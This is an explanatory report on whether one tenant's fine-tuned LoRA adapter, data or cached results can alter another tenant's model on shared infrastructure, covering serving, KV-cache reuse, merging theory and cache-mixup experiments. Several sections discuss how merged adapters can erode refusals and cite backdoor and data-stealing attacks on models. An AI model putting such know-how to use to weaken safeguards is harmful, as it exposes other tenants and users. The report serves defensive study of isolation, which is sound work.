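# Cross-tenant interference when many parties fine-tune one shared base model

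## How many customers come to share one base model

Cross-tenant interference occurs when one customer's weights, data or requests change another customer's AI model. It can arise because few companies train their own large language model. Most adapt an existing one, called the base model, to their work, and the provider that hosts the adapted models saves money by running many of them on the same machines. Cloud engineers call each customer of such a system a tenant. People also download adapted models from public collections and combine several into one, so a single model ends up containing the work of strangers.

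The concern here is safety behaviour, meaning how a model responds to harmful requests and especially whether it refuses them. Developers usually train a base model to refuse such requests before letting tenants adapt it. A tenant's changes can weaken those refusals in its own model, and the question is whether they can also weaken them in another tenant's model. A provider offers isolation if no tenant's outputs depend on what other tenants do. Isolation is different from confidentiality, which means that others cannot read a tenant's data. A system could keep all data confidential and still let one tenant's activity change another's outputs.

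### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for customers of its Foundry cloud service, recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and aiming for hundreds or thousands. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so each customer gets a new model as large as the original. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, that meant a 350 GB model for each customer.

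Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction on the side:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them back to full size. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

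A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the value that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its example, A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or one for every 256 in W. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix at rank 4, which reduced the checkpoint for each customized model from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customized models then take about 354 GB, including the shared base model, while a hundred full copies would take 35 TB.

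The trained matrix pairs from all the modified layers together form an adapter. A small adapter can have a large effect. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tested, although SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LoRA-trained models often give lower-quality output.

### Keeping an adapter separate or folding it in

After training, the operator can compute W + BA once and store the result. The merged model is as fast as the base model, but it is a full-size copy that serves only one adapter. Hu and colleagues noted that an operator can subtract one adapter and add the next, which saves memory, but the machine still handles only one customer's requests at a time.

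The other option is to leave W unchanged and compute BAx separately for each request. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a serving system that does this. The system first computes Wx, which takes more compute than BAx, for all waiting requests together, whichever adapter each one uses. It then computes BAx adapter by adapter. It keeps every adapter in main memory and copies to the graphics processor (GPU) only those that the current requests use. In the paper's tests, a single GPU served thousands of adapters with little overhead.

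Engineers call this multi-adapter serving, and it is commercially attractive because it requires fewer GPUs. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five customers who each use only a tenth of a dedicated GPU's capacity. If each customer has a separate adapter on the shared base model, one GPU can serve all five.

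Separate adapters are also the better starting point for isolation. A request passes through W, which no tenant's fine-tuning has changed, and through the tenant's own A and B. No other tenant's trained weights are used in the calculation, as long as the software picks the right adapter. Researchers have studied that condition much less than speed. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 62 such systems and found none that addressed performance isolation between tenants or the admission of untrusted adapters.

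### Batching and the KV cache

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. With only one request, most of the chip's computing power sits idle. Serving software therefore processes many requests together in a batch, so that it can read the weights once for all of them. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how current systems re-form the batch after every step, removing finished requests and adding new ones. A tenant's request can thus share a batch with different requests from one token to the next, and the tenant can't choose which ones. In exact arithmetic, and in most model designs, the other requests don't change the answer, because each request has its own rows of the input and those rows don't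 affect any other request's.

Requests also compete for space in the KV cache. For each token, the model computes vectors called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. For a model with 13 billion weights, Kwon and colleagues put the cache's size at 800 KB per token, or up to 1.6 GB for one long request. Many systems also reuse stored blocks across requests that open with the same text, such as a standard set of instructions. But the stored vectors depend on the weights that produced them, so a cache filled by one adapter is generally wrong for another, as Kliukovkin points out. To prevent such reuse, the widely used serving engine vLLM looks up each block with a key that covers the block's tokens, all the text before them and the identity of the LoRA adapter, according to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*. If the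 key left out the adapter, a tenant's reply could depend partly on another tenant's weights. An operator can also add a "salt", a value that restricts reuse to requests carrying the same one.

### Merging and task vectors

In merging, tenants' weights are no longer separate at all. Engineers sometimes use the word for folding one adapter into its base model, but here it means combining the weights of several fine-tuned models or adapters into one model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, supplied the usual vocabulary. A task vector τ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's:

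τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

To merge several models, one adds their task vectors to the base model with a scaling factor λ, which Ilharco and colleagues chose by trying values on held-out data:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

For a LoRA adapter, the task vector of a matrix is BA. Merging two adapters therefore gives W + λ(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), and every request passes through both parties' changes, no matter who sends it.

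Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors on image classifiers. Models that combined two tasks kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. They also tested subtraction on the language model GPT-2 Large, which originally produced toxic text in 4.8% of samples. Fine-tuning it on toxic comments raised the figure to 57%, and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered it to 0.8%. GPT-2 is a very old and small model, but the result illustrates that a task vector can carry harmful tendencies as well as skills.

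Merging works because the models were fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that such models tend to stay close enough together that weights between them also work well, whereas averaging models trained independently usually destroys what both had learned. They also describe more complex methods, some of which discard part of each task vector before adding, and free toolkits such as MergeKit that let people with little technical background merge models.

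### How researchers measure refusal

To test refusal, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and have a judge decide which replies comply. The share of requests the model complies with is the harmful response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate or harmful score.

*Mood Matters* (2026), a typical recent example, sampled ten replies to each request and counted the request as a success for the attacker if WildGuard, a model built to judge replies, labelled at least one of them both compliant and harmful. The researchers also labelled 120 replies by hand and agreed with WildGuard on 91.7% of them. *HarmBench* (2024) lists earlier studies that judged replies by searching for fixed strings of text, asking GPT-4, training a classifier or having people read everything.

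The choice of evaluator and cutoff can change the measured attack success rate considerably. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight evaluators scored the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack, and the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. They were unanimous on 928 replies, so the whole spread came from the other 112. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters labeled compliant replies as "evasion" and so under-reported successful attacks more than twentyfold, even though one of them agreed with a much stronger judge on nearly four fifths of the material.

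The test requests can also be flawed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points to test sets in which many supposedly harmful requests are harmless, so a model "fails" by answering a reasonable question. We therefore can't tell much about which model is safer by comparing a 30% failure rate in one paper with a 10% rate in another. It is more useful to measure how much the rate changes within one study, using the same requests and the same judge, when another party's weights or requests are added. Even that comparison can mislead if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other.

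### Three arrangements

Tenants of one base model can stand in three different relations to each other, and the risks differ accordingly.

| Arrangement | What the tenants share | Trained changes that act on a tenant's request |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters served side by side | Base model, batches, GPU memory | The tenant's own |
| Adapters trained side by side | Base model, training machines, training steps | The tenant's own |
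| Adapters or models merged into one | A single set of weights | Everyone's |

Tenants share hardware and software when a provider trains or serves their adapters side by side, but interference between them would require a software fault, a side effect of the hardware or some less direct path. If someone merges the adapters, each party's changes apply to every request by design, though it is still an open question how much those changes alter the model's refusals.

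Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American company Thinking Machines, trains models for several users side by side. According to the company's *Under the Hood*, a pool of machines works in lock-step, and each step can compute and apply updates for several LoRA models, "often from different users". The company compares this to several models time-sharing one large training run. Each user trains a separate adapter. The one effect of sharing that the company acknowledges is on speed, since a user with a small batch of examples waits as long for each step as a user with a large batch.

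### The services on offer in late 2026

Hosted fine-tuning is moving to other providers as OpenAI closes its service in stages. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also began turning away organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano already had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026.

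Other providers still offer fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft offered LoRA fine-tuning for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5 (in a private preview), and four models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.3 70B. Amazon hosts customers' LoRA adapters on SageMaker AI and Bedrock. Robinson and colleagues, who work at Amazon, describe serving many adapters at once on shared copies of open models such as GPT-OSS and Qwen. Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that its full weights were free to download and that customers could already fine-tune it on Tinker. All these companies make promises about keeping customers apart, but the promises differ in what they cover.

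Companies mostly keep secret how many adapters share a base model. Kliukovkin cites one research team that used production data to count more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, with the five busiest receiving more than 70% of requests.

On the Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing models, Kliukovkin found 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters of seven popular base models on 24 November 2026. Of the 7,077 whose settings he could read, all but 26 were LoRA adapters with a valid rank, and the median rank was 16. An earlier snapshot that he cites covered 156,438 adapter repositories. In his census, 1% of the adapters received 30% of the downloads, so a flaw in one of them could reach far more merged models than a flaw in a typical adapter.

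## What theory says about when one customer's changes can reach another

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave computer security an exact definition of isolation, based on a property they called non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Applied to fine-tuned models, this definition supports a strong argument that adapters served side by side are safe from each other, but no such argument for merged adapters.

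### An exact definition of isolation

Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a machine that is always in some state. Users issue commands, commands change the state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and let P(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from group G. Then G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible sequence w,

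output to u after w = output to u after P(w)

A group is isolated if it does not interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it. In a service that hosts fine-tuned models, the users are tenants, and the commands include uploading an adapter, starting a training job and sending a request. Suppose a tenant sends a harmful request and the model refuses. If the service isolates its tenants, the model would give the same refusal, word for word, if we replayed the service's whole history without the other tenants' uploads, jobs and requests.

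Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* warn that the property is harder to define for randomized systems. The natural extension is to require that the probability of every possible reply stay the same, not only that the same replies remain possible. The notes give the example of a system that reveals a secret letter with 99.9% probability and otherwise shows a random one. An observer can never rule out any letter, yet the system gives the secret away almost every time. Similarly, one tenant might raise another's harmful response rate from 1% to 90% without making any new reply possible.

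We also have to decide what counts as output. In *Token Latency Fairness* (2026), heavy use by one client made another wait up to 60 times longer for the first token of a reply. If delays count, hardly any shared service isolates its tenants. Safety behaviour depends on the text of the reply, so it makes sense to count only the text. Even then, isolation is stricter than safety requires. A service fails to isolate its tenants if one tenant's activity changes a single comma in a refusal sent to another, even though the model still refuses.

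A tenant can't confirm isolation by reading its own logs. Purdue University explains that non-interference concerns how a program behaves across different inputs, so watching a single run cannot establish it. Establishing it requires comparing runs with and without the other tenants, or analysing the program itself. The definition also doesn't cover information that passes between users outside the system. If one tenant publishes text and another trains on it, the second tenant's model may change even though the service isolates both perfectly.

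### The argument for adapters served side by side

The case for side-by-side serving rests on four premises:

1. The base weights W stay frozen.
2. Each request uses its own tenant's adapter and no other.
3. The rows of a batch do not affect each other.
4. The software never gives a request stored results that belong to a different adapter or that the tenant may not share.

If all four hold, a reply depends only on W, the tenant's own A and B, the tenant's own request and some random numbers. Other tenants control none of these, so deleting their commands does not change the reply. The argument works for any network and any neighbour, including one whose adapter was trained to comply with every harmful request.

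The base stays frozen only if the server doesn't merge adapters into it, and some systems sometimes do. Kliukovkin describes how dLoRA switches between merging an adapter into W and computing it separately. While an adapter is merged, the software must keep other tenants' requests away from the altered weights, and afterwards it must restore W exactly. Subtracting BA may leave small rounding errors, which would affect every later request. Keeping a clean copy of W avoids these errors but uses more memory.

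To use the right adapter, a server has to identify it correctly. A server process typically refers to each adapter by a number, but Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, point out that two processes may give the same adapter different numbers. A file path is unreliable too, because someone can replace the file. One of their implementations identifies an adapter by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a replaced file gets a new identity.

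Compression can make adapters depend on each other without any such mistake. Kliukovkin classifies 25 of his 62 serving systems as approximate, meaning that they change the outputs somewhat to save time or memory. Many of these shortcuts treat each adapter separately, but one system, Compress-then-Serve, expresses a collection of adapters in a shared basis, a common set of building blocks. The best basis depends on the collection, so adding one tenant's adapter can change the compressed version of another's.

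Ordinary matrix multiplication keeps the rows of a batch separate, but they can mix when an operation computes a single number from the whole batch. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, found more than 200 models on Hugging Face in which dynamic quantization lets information pass between rows. Dynamic quantization rounds numbers to evenly spaced values and sets the spacing from the data being processed. Suppose there are 127 steps between zero and the largest value in the batch. If the largest value is 1, each step is about 0.008, and a value of 0.03 becomes 0.031. If another tenant's row contains a 10, each step grows to about 0.08, and 0.03 becomes 0. Setting the spacing separately for each row would prevent this.

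One tenant's requests can also affect another's in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network. In expert choice routing, each part takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, so one tenant's tokens can displace another's.

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that analyses a model's sequence of operations and proves non-interference between the rows of a batch. They designed it to catch models whose architecture has been altered to pass data between users. A tenant who uploads only LoRA weights can't make such a change, since the weights are numbers that the server puts into fixed operations. The proof covers only the model. It assumes that the server handles batching and routing correctly, the compiler translates the model faithfully, and KV cache handling leaks nothing.

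Song and colleagues give an exact rule for stored results. Let KV(x, c) be the keys and values that a model computes for text x under configuration c, which includes the adapter. Let Key(x, c) be the label under which the software stores them. Then:

if KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂), then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

The labels must also differ whenever two requests are not allowed to share results, even if the results would be identical. A system can break the rule even when each of its parts works as intended. For example, each server's own cache may separate adapters properly, but several servers may share an external store that labels entries only by their text and a few facts about the base model. A request under one adapter can then retrieve vectors computed under another, a failure that Song and colleagues reproduced in widely used software. Their remedy adds five things to the label: the adapter,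 the precision of the weights, the version of the weights, the format of the stored data, and the salt that limits sharing. If another setting also affected the stored vectors, it would have to be added too.

Operators sometimes deliberately reuse results that a different model computed. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, let adapters continue from vectors that the base model had computed, which saved time but lost some accuracy. This changes a tenant's model but isn't interference between tenants, because no other tenant's adapter produced the vectors.

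Much the same argument applies to adapters trained side by side. A tenant's training error depends on W, its own adapter and its own examples, so another tenant's examples do not affect the direction of its weight updates. A shared calculation could again let one tenant affect another. For example, training software often caps the size of each update, and if it applied one cap to all tenants' updates combined, a tenant with erratic data would shrink the other tenants' updates.

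Isolation therefore depends on the software. Goguen and Meseguer warned that verifying a design isn't enough, because someone must also verify that the code follows it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* adds that security properties tend not to survive the usual step-by-step route from a design to a finished program. The failures above involve caches, batches and adapter numbers, none of which appear in the equation h = Wx + BAx.

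### Why merging offers no such guarantee

Merging gives up the premise that each request uses only its own tenant's adapter. With two adapters, a merged layer computes

h = Wx + λB₁A₁x + λB₂A₂x

Removing the second party's update deletes the last term. The first party's result stays the same only if B₂A₂x = 0 for every input x it sends. Ordinary LoRA training does not ensure this, because each party trains without seeing the other's inputs.

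A toy example shows how this can affect refusals. Suppose a model scores each harmful request and refuses if the score exceeds 1. The base model gives one such request a score of 1.5, and each of two adapters lowers that score by 0.3.

| Model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Base model with either adapter alone | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | Refuses |
| Both adapters added | 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 | Complies |
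| Both adapters averaged | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | Refuses |

Each adapter passes a safety test by itself, and neither party has done anything wrong by the usual standard, but the merged model complies because the two small losses add up. Its score is 1.5 − 0.6λ, where λ is the scaling factor, so it starts to comply when λ reaches about 0.83. Someone who chooses λ only for good performance on ordinary tasks could cross that line without noticing. Merging can also restore refusal. If one adapter lowers the score by 0.6 and another raises it by 0.3, the model complies with the first adapter alone but refuses when the two are merged.

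In this example averaging is always safe if every adapter is safe alone, because the average of several numbers above 1 is also above 1. This doesn't carry over to real networks, because they are not linear. A simple case is a network with two layers that each multiply by a single number, so its output is w₂w₁x. Both numbers are 0 in the base model. One adapter changes w₁ to 1 and the other changes w₂ to 1. Either one alone leaves the output at 0. Added together they give an output of x, and averaged they give 0.25x. The merged network does something that neither adapter does, and testing the adapters separately would not have revealed it. Real models have dozens of layers and many operations more complicated than multiplication, so changes can reinforce each other, cancel out or produce something new. The refusal example shows only that two adapters can be safe apart and unsafe together,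 not how often that happens. Researchers have produced such combinations deliberately, in attacks called Colluding LoRA and TrojanMerge.

### Averaging the factors instead of the products

Only the product BA affects the model, but it may seem natural to merge two adapters by averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately. This gives a different result from averaging the products:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

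Each of the last two terms multiplies one party's B by the other party's A, a combination neither party trained or tested. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. Suppose one adapter has B = 2 and A = 0, and the other has B = 0 and A = 2. Both products are 0, so neither adapter changes the model. The averaged factors are B = 1 and A = 1, and their product is 1, so the merged adapter does change the model.

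Averaging factors can also erase a change that two adapters share. An adapter with B = 1 and A = 1 is equivalent to one with B = −1 and A = −1, since both products are 1, but averaging their factors gives 0 for both B and A. The result therefore depends partly on how training split each product into factors, even though the split doesn't affect what each adapter does on its own.

This problem matters in federated learning, in which many parties train on their own data and a server repeatedly combines their updates. *Dysco* (2026) gives a bound on how well such training converges, with a separate term for interference, and its merging method reduces that term compared with plain averaging of LoRA adapters. The bound covers training progress, not refusals. Anyone merging only once can avoid the cross terms by adding the products, or equivalently by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking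 A₁ on A₂. Two adapters of rank 16 then become one of rank 32. This removes the error from averaging factors, but the merged model still contains the sum of the parties' actual changes.

### When merged adapters interfere

The condition B₂A₂x = 0 holds when the input x is orthogonal (at right angles) to the few directions along which A₂ measures it, and the adapter then has no effect on x. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers, which compute a score for each class and choose the highest, and assumes that the inputs for different tasks are orthogonal. Under this assumption, a trained adapter responds only to inputs like those in its own training data, and merging the adapters leaves the scores on the base model's original data exactly as they were. If the classes were "refuse" and "comply", the merged model would make the same choice as the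 base model on every request in that data.

Adding adapters still has a cost. Xu and colleagues measure how safe a decision is by its normalized margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score, divided by the overall size of the weights. If the base weights have size ρ and the adapters, after scaling, have sizes Θ₁ to Θₙ, then

new margin = old margin × ρ / √(ρ² + Θ₁² + … + Θₙ²)

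The margin shrinks with each added adapter but never reaches zero. If every adapter is half the size of the base weights, one adapter leaves 89% of the original margin, four leave 71% and twelve leave 50%. As the margin shrinks, a smaller change to the input can flip the decision.

Orthogonality probably would not hold where safety depends on it. A tenant that fine-tunes on chemistry questions trains on inputs that resemble harmful chemistry requests, so its adapter will probably respond to those requests too. The theory also covers only the training data, and Xu and colleagues call near-orthogonality a strong assumption in practice. In their tests on six image and text classification benchmarks, models merged with each of six methods kept on average about 93% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. On one benchmark, TerraIncognita, the merged models kept only 64% to 66%.

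*LoRA on the Go* (2025), which proposes a merging method, gives a more general reason for optimism, arguing that low-rank changes to a frozen base model stay within small subspaces and so interfere less. A rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 columns responds to only 16 of 4,096 independent directions, and two sets of 16 chosen at random would hardly overlap. But training doesn't choose them at random, and adapters for similar work may well use similar directions. A small change can also be enough to affect refusals. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier research that linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and a rank-1 change can alter what a matrix outputs along one direction.

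Some merging methods try to keep adapters separate. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this for image generators by randomly assigning each number in a layer's output to at most one adapter, so that the adapters' contributions are always orthogonal. They trained 30 adapters, each for one object or other concept, and merged every pair. Enforcing orthogonality did not keep the two concepts more distinct in the images than simply adding the adapters did. Volunteers chose simple addition in 81.3% of comparisons, apparently because its images were better quality.

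Orthogonal outputs are not enough to prevent interference, as the refusal example shows. Suppose the refusal score of 1.5 is the sum of two parts of 0.75 each. One adapter lowers the first part by 0.3, and the other lowers the second part by 0.3. The changes, (−0.3, 0) and (0, −0.3), are orthogonal, but the total still falls to 0.9. Xu and colleagues' result requires each adapter to produce no change on the other party's inputs, which is a much stronger condition than orthogonal outputs.

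Interference can also be one-way. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied merged image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is in the input. They isolated each backdoor as the difference in weights between a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Adding one backdoor's weight difference could strengthen a second backdoor even when adding the second's did not strengthen the first. A party that finds its own model unharmed by a merge therefore can't assume that the other party's is unharmed too.

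What an adapter has learned may matter as much as its geometry. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* that averaging or selecting adapters often failed to combine knowledge from logically separate datasets, but could succeed when the datasets shared solution templates, such as patterns of reasoning or reusable code. They did not test refusals, so it is only a guess that two adapters that both encourage compliance might combine well, while two that each hold half of some dangerous knowledge might not. The merging method also matters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Representation Geometry of LoRA Model Merging* that one family of methods mainly keeps what the adapters have in common, while another better preserves what is specific to each, so a safety test of two adapters merged one way may not hold when they are merged another way.

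### The number of possible combinations

Theory can't predict which merges are safe, so someone has to test them, but there are far too many to test them all. With n adapters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 adapters make 49,995,000 pairs. At one minute per pair, a single machine would need about 95 years. There are about 167 billion sets of three, and people can merge any pair or set with different scaling factors.

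The counting argument means only that a marketplace can't certify every combination of its adapters in advance. People will only ever use a tiny fraction of those combinations, and whoever deploys a merged model can test it like any other. Small collections are also manageable, as Zhang and colleagues showed by merging all 435 pairs of their 30 adapters.

A marketplace could instead test combinations of its most popular adapters, but the share of merges this would cover depends on how concentrated demand is. In Kliukovkin's census, the top 10% of adapters received 51% of recent downloads. With 10,000 adapters, the top 10% would be 1,000 adapters, which form 499,500 pairs. If people picked both members of a pair independently and in proportion to downloads, those pairs would account for about 26% of merges. An older snapshot that he cites put the top 10% at 94.2% of downloads, which would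 raise the share to about 89%. Both estimates are rough, since people who merge adapters may choose differently from people who just download them.

Testing the deployed model works less well when the system chooses and merges adapters separately for each request. *LoRA on the Go* selects 20 adapters for each input and merges them with weights that depend on the input. A pool of 100 adapters contains more than 10²⁰ sets of 20. Kliukovkin describes a serving system, DyMerge-LoRA, that also fuses several adapters on the GPU for individual requests. A safety test of such a system covers only the combinations that the test requests trigger, and a harmful request worded differently might trigger another. Even for a fixed merge, the result applies only to the exact files tested, so the user has to repeat the test after merging in a new version of any adapter.

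## Experiments on cached computation reused under the wrong adapter

In September 2026, Song and colleagues reported how a model's answers change when a cache shared between machines gives it results computed under another tenant's adapter. This mix-up can happen without an attacker or a hardware fault. In their worst result with adapters, a model's accuracy at labelling reviews fell from 94% to 64% when it received the other adapter's stored results.

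### How one tenant's results reach another

A model has to compute keys and values for the whole prompt before it can start its reply. This is slow for long prompts, so operators want to reuse the results. Each machine keeps a local cache, and an external store such as LMCache or Mooncake can hold copies for the whole fleet. Software called a connector links each machine's serving engine to the store.

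Suppose tenants A and B use different adapters on the same base model, and their prompts begin with the same few hundred words.

1. A's request arrives at machine 1. The engine computes the keys and values with A's adapter and caches them locally under a label that includes the adapter.
2. The connector copies them to the shared store. The engine hasn't told it which adapter was active, so it builds a key from the text and some basic facts about the base model.
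3. B's request arrives at machine 2, which has nothing suitable in its local cache. The connector looks in the shared store.
4. The text and the base model are the same, so the key is the same, and the store returns A's results.
5. Machine 2 skips that part of the prompt and generates B's reply using B's adapter and A's keys and values.

To produce each new token, an attention layer computes a query vector q, compares it with the stored keys K, and takes a weighted average of the stored values V:

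output = softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. After a wrong match, q comes from B's adapter, but K and V for the reused text come from A's. The calculation runs normally and the system reports no error.

Song and colleagues read the source code of three connectors for vLLM: LMCache's, vLLM's own filesystem store and the Mooncake integration. Each receives the tokens, the model's name, the number format of the cache and two facts about how the model is split across GPUs, but not the adapter's identity, the version of the weights or the salt operators can use to keep tenants apart. LMCache accepts an optional extra tag, but only outside the engine's standard request record. Since separate teams developed the three connectors, Song and colleagues attribute the omission to the general practice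 of labelling stored results by their text, not to a bug in one product.

Engineers already knew about parts of the problem. A 2024 entry in vLLM's issue tracker records a possible conflict between prefix caching and multiple adapters, and LMCache's developers closed a request for adapter-aware keys as "not planned". One deployment guide tells operators to switch to a new section of the store whenever they change adapters. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo describes a router that computes separate labels for each adapter, but a router only chooses which machine handles a request, so this doesn't guarantee that an external store also separates cached data by adapter.

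### How much the wrong cache changes answers

Song and colleagues had one process fill the shared store under one configuration and a second process, on another GPU, send the same text under a different configuration. They used a counter inside the engine to confirm that the second process had loaded stored tokens, then compared its answers with those it gave with the shared store off. They reproduced wrong matches on vLLM, through LMCache and the filesystem store, and on another serving engine, SGLang. The tests covered 12 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They checked Mooncake by reading its code.

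With one adapter fine-tuned on English and another on French, the cache returned the other adapter's results for all 30 test prompts, and 25 of the 30 replies changed. To test whether such reuse also made replies less accurate, the researchers trained pairs of adapters to classify reviews as positive or negative. One adapter in each pair was trained to give the usual labels and the other to give the opposite ones, and each was scored against the labels it was trained to give. On 100 short reviews, the inverted adapter's accuracy fell from 94% to 64% when it used the standard adapter's cache. It misclassified 32 reviews that it had previously got right, and correctly classified 2 that it had previously got wrong.

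On 200 longer film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 71.5%, and 28.5% of the answers carried the other adapter's label. The last two figures must add up to 100% if every reply is one of two labels, so the relabelling doesn't show by itself that the model was applying the other adapter's rule. A model that answered some reviews at random would produce the same pattern.

Other tests make confusion a less likely explanation. When an instruction-tuned model used the cache of the plain model it was trained from, it retrieved the wrong cached results on 18 of 20 prompts but scored 94% with either cache. Rounding the weights to a lower precision also produces slightly different keys and values. Sharing a cache between precisions changed 34 of 40 replies but caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on sentiment, reasoning or finding facts in a text. So using another model's cache does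 little harm if the two models would have given the same answer. The large losses came when the models had learned contradictory rules and the shared text was enough to determine the answer.

Another null result fits this explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 96% of requests used a cache from a different version of the model, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 71%, a drop that could be due to chance. The cached question was about seventy tokens long, and the model then generated the solution with its own weights.

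The effect also seems weaker in larger models. Song and colleagues merged opposed sentiment training into full copies of several Qwen2.5 models, to simulate a provider replacing one model version with another, and tested each on 300 reviews using vLLM.

| Model size | Accuracy with own cache | Accuracy with the other version's cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 94.7% | 90.0% |
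| 14 billion | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| 32 billion | 95.7% | 94.3% |

The difference at 32 billion parameters is small enough to be due to chance. The trend is encouraging because many commercial models are larger than that, but it comes from one model family and one easy task.

The researchers also varied how much of the cached prompt was foreign, keeping the reviews, model and adapters fixed. With none of it foreign, accuracy was 92%. With a quarter foreign, which in this test was 33 tokens, accuracy fell to 76%, and it stayed there when they replaced half, three quarters or all of the prompt's cache. The share of answers carrying the other adapter's label rose from 8% to 25%. This is good evidence that the cached vectors cause the errors, since nothing else changed. It also means that a shared opening can be enough to cause errors, even if the rest of the two tenants' prompts differ.

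### How often wrong matches would happen

Song and colleagues estimated how often requests would receive foreign results, using tenants whose models differed in numerical precision, not in their adapters. The tenants shared eight system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before each user's message. When the researchers filled the store under one precision and then replayed the requests under the other, 167 of 200 requests (83.5%) received foreign results. When they mixed the two kinds of traffic and each kind had a machine whose local cache already held the right results, 3 of 200 requests (1.5%) received foreign results.

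The rate of foreign results depends heavily on how the operator distributes requests. On four machines with 32 system prompts, spreading requests evenly gave foreign results in about 10% of cases. Returning related requests to the same machine almost eliminated them, because that machine usually had the right results in its local cache. A newly started machine has an empty local cache, so it consults the store on every request. In the tests, such a machine received foreign results every time if another configuration had filled the store. An operator that adds machines at busy times could therefore see brief surges of wrong answers.

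These rates may not carry over to adapters. A wrong match requires identical text from the beginning, which tenants who write their own system prompts will rarely have. The store also saves text in fixed-size chunks, so a shared opening shorter than one chunk never causes a match. In some tests a chunk was 128 tokens, longer than many default system prompts. However, tenants may copy the same long template, or one company may run several adapters with the same instructions. Adapters also fill local caches faster because each needs its own copy of the same text, and that sends more requests to the shared store. These guesses can't be checked against public usage data because the available records don't identify which adapter produced each cached entry.

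### What SGLang fixed

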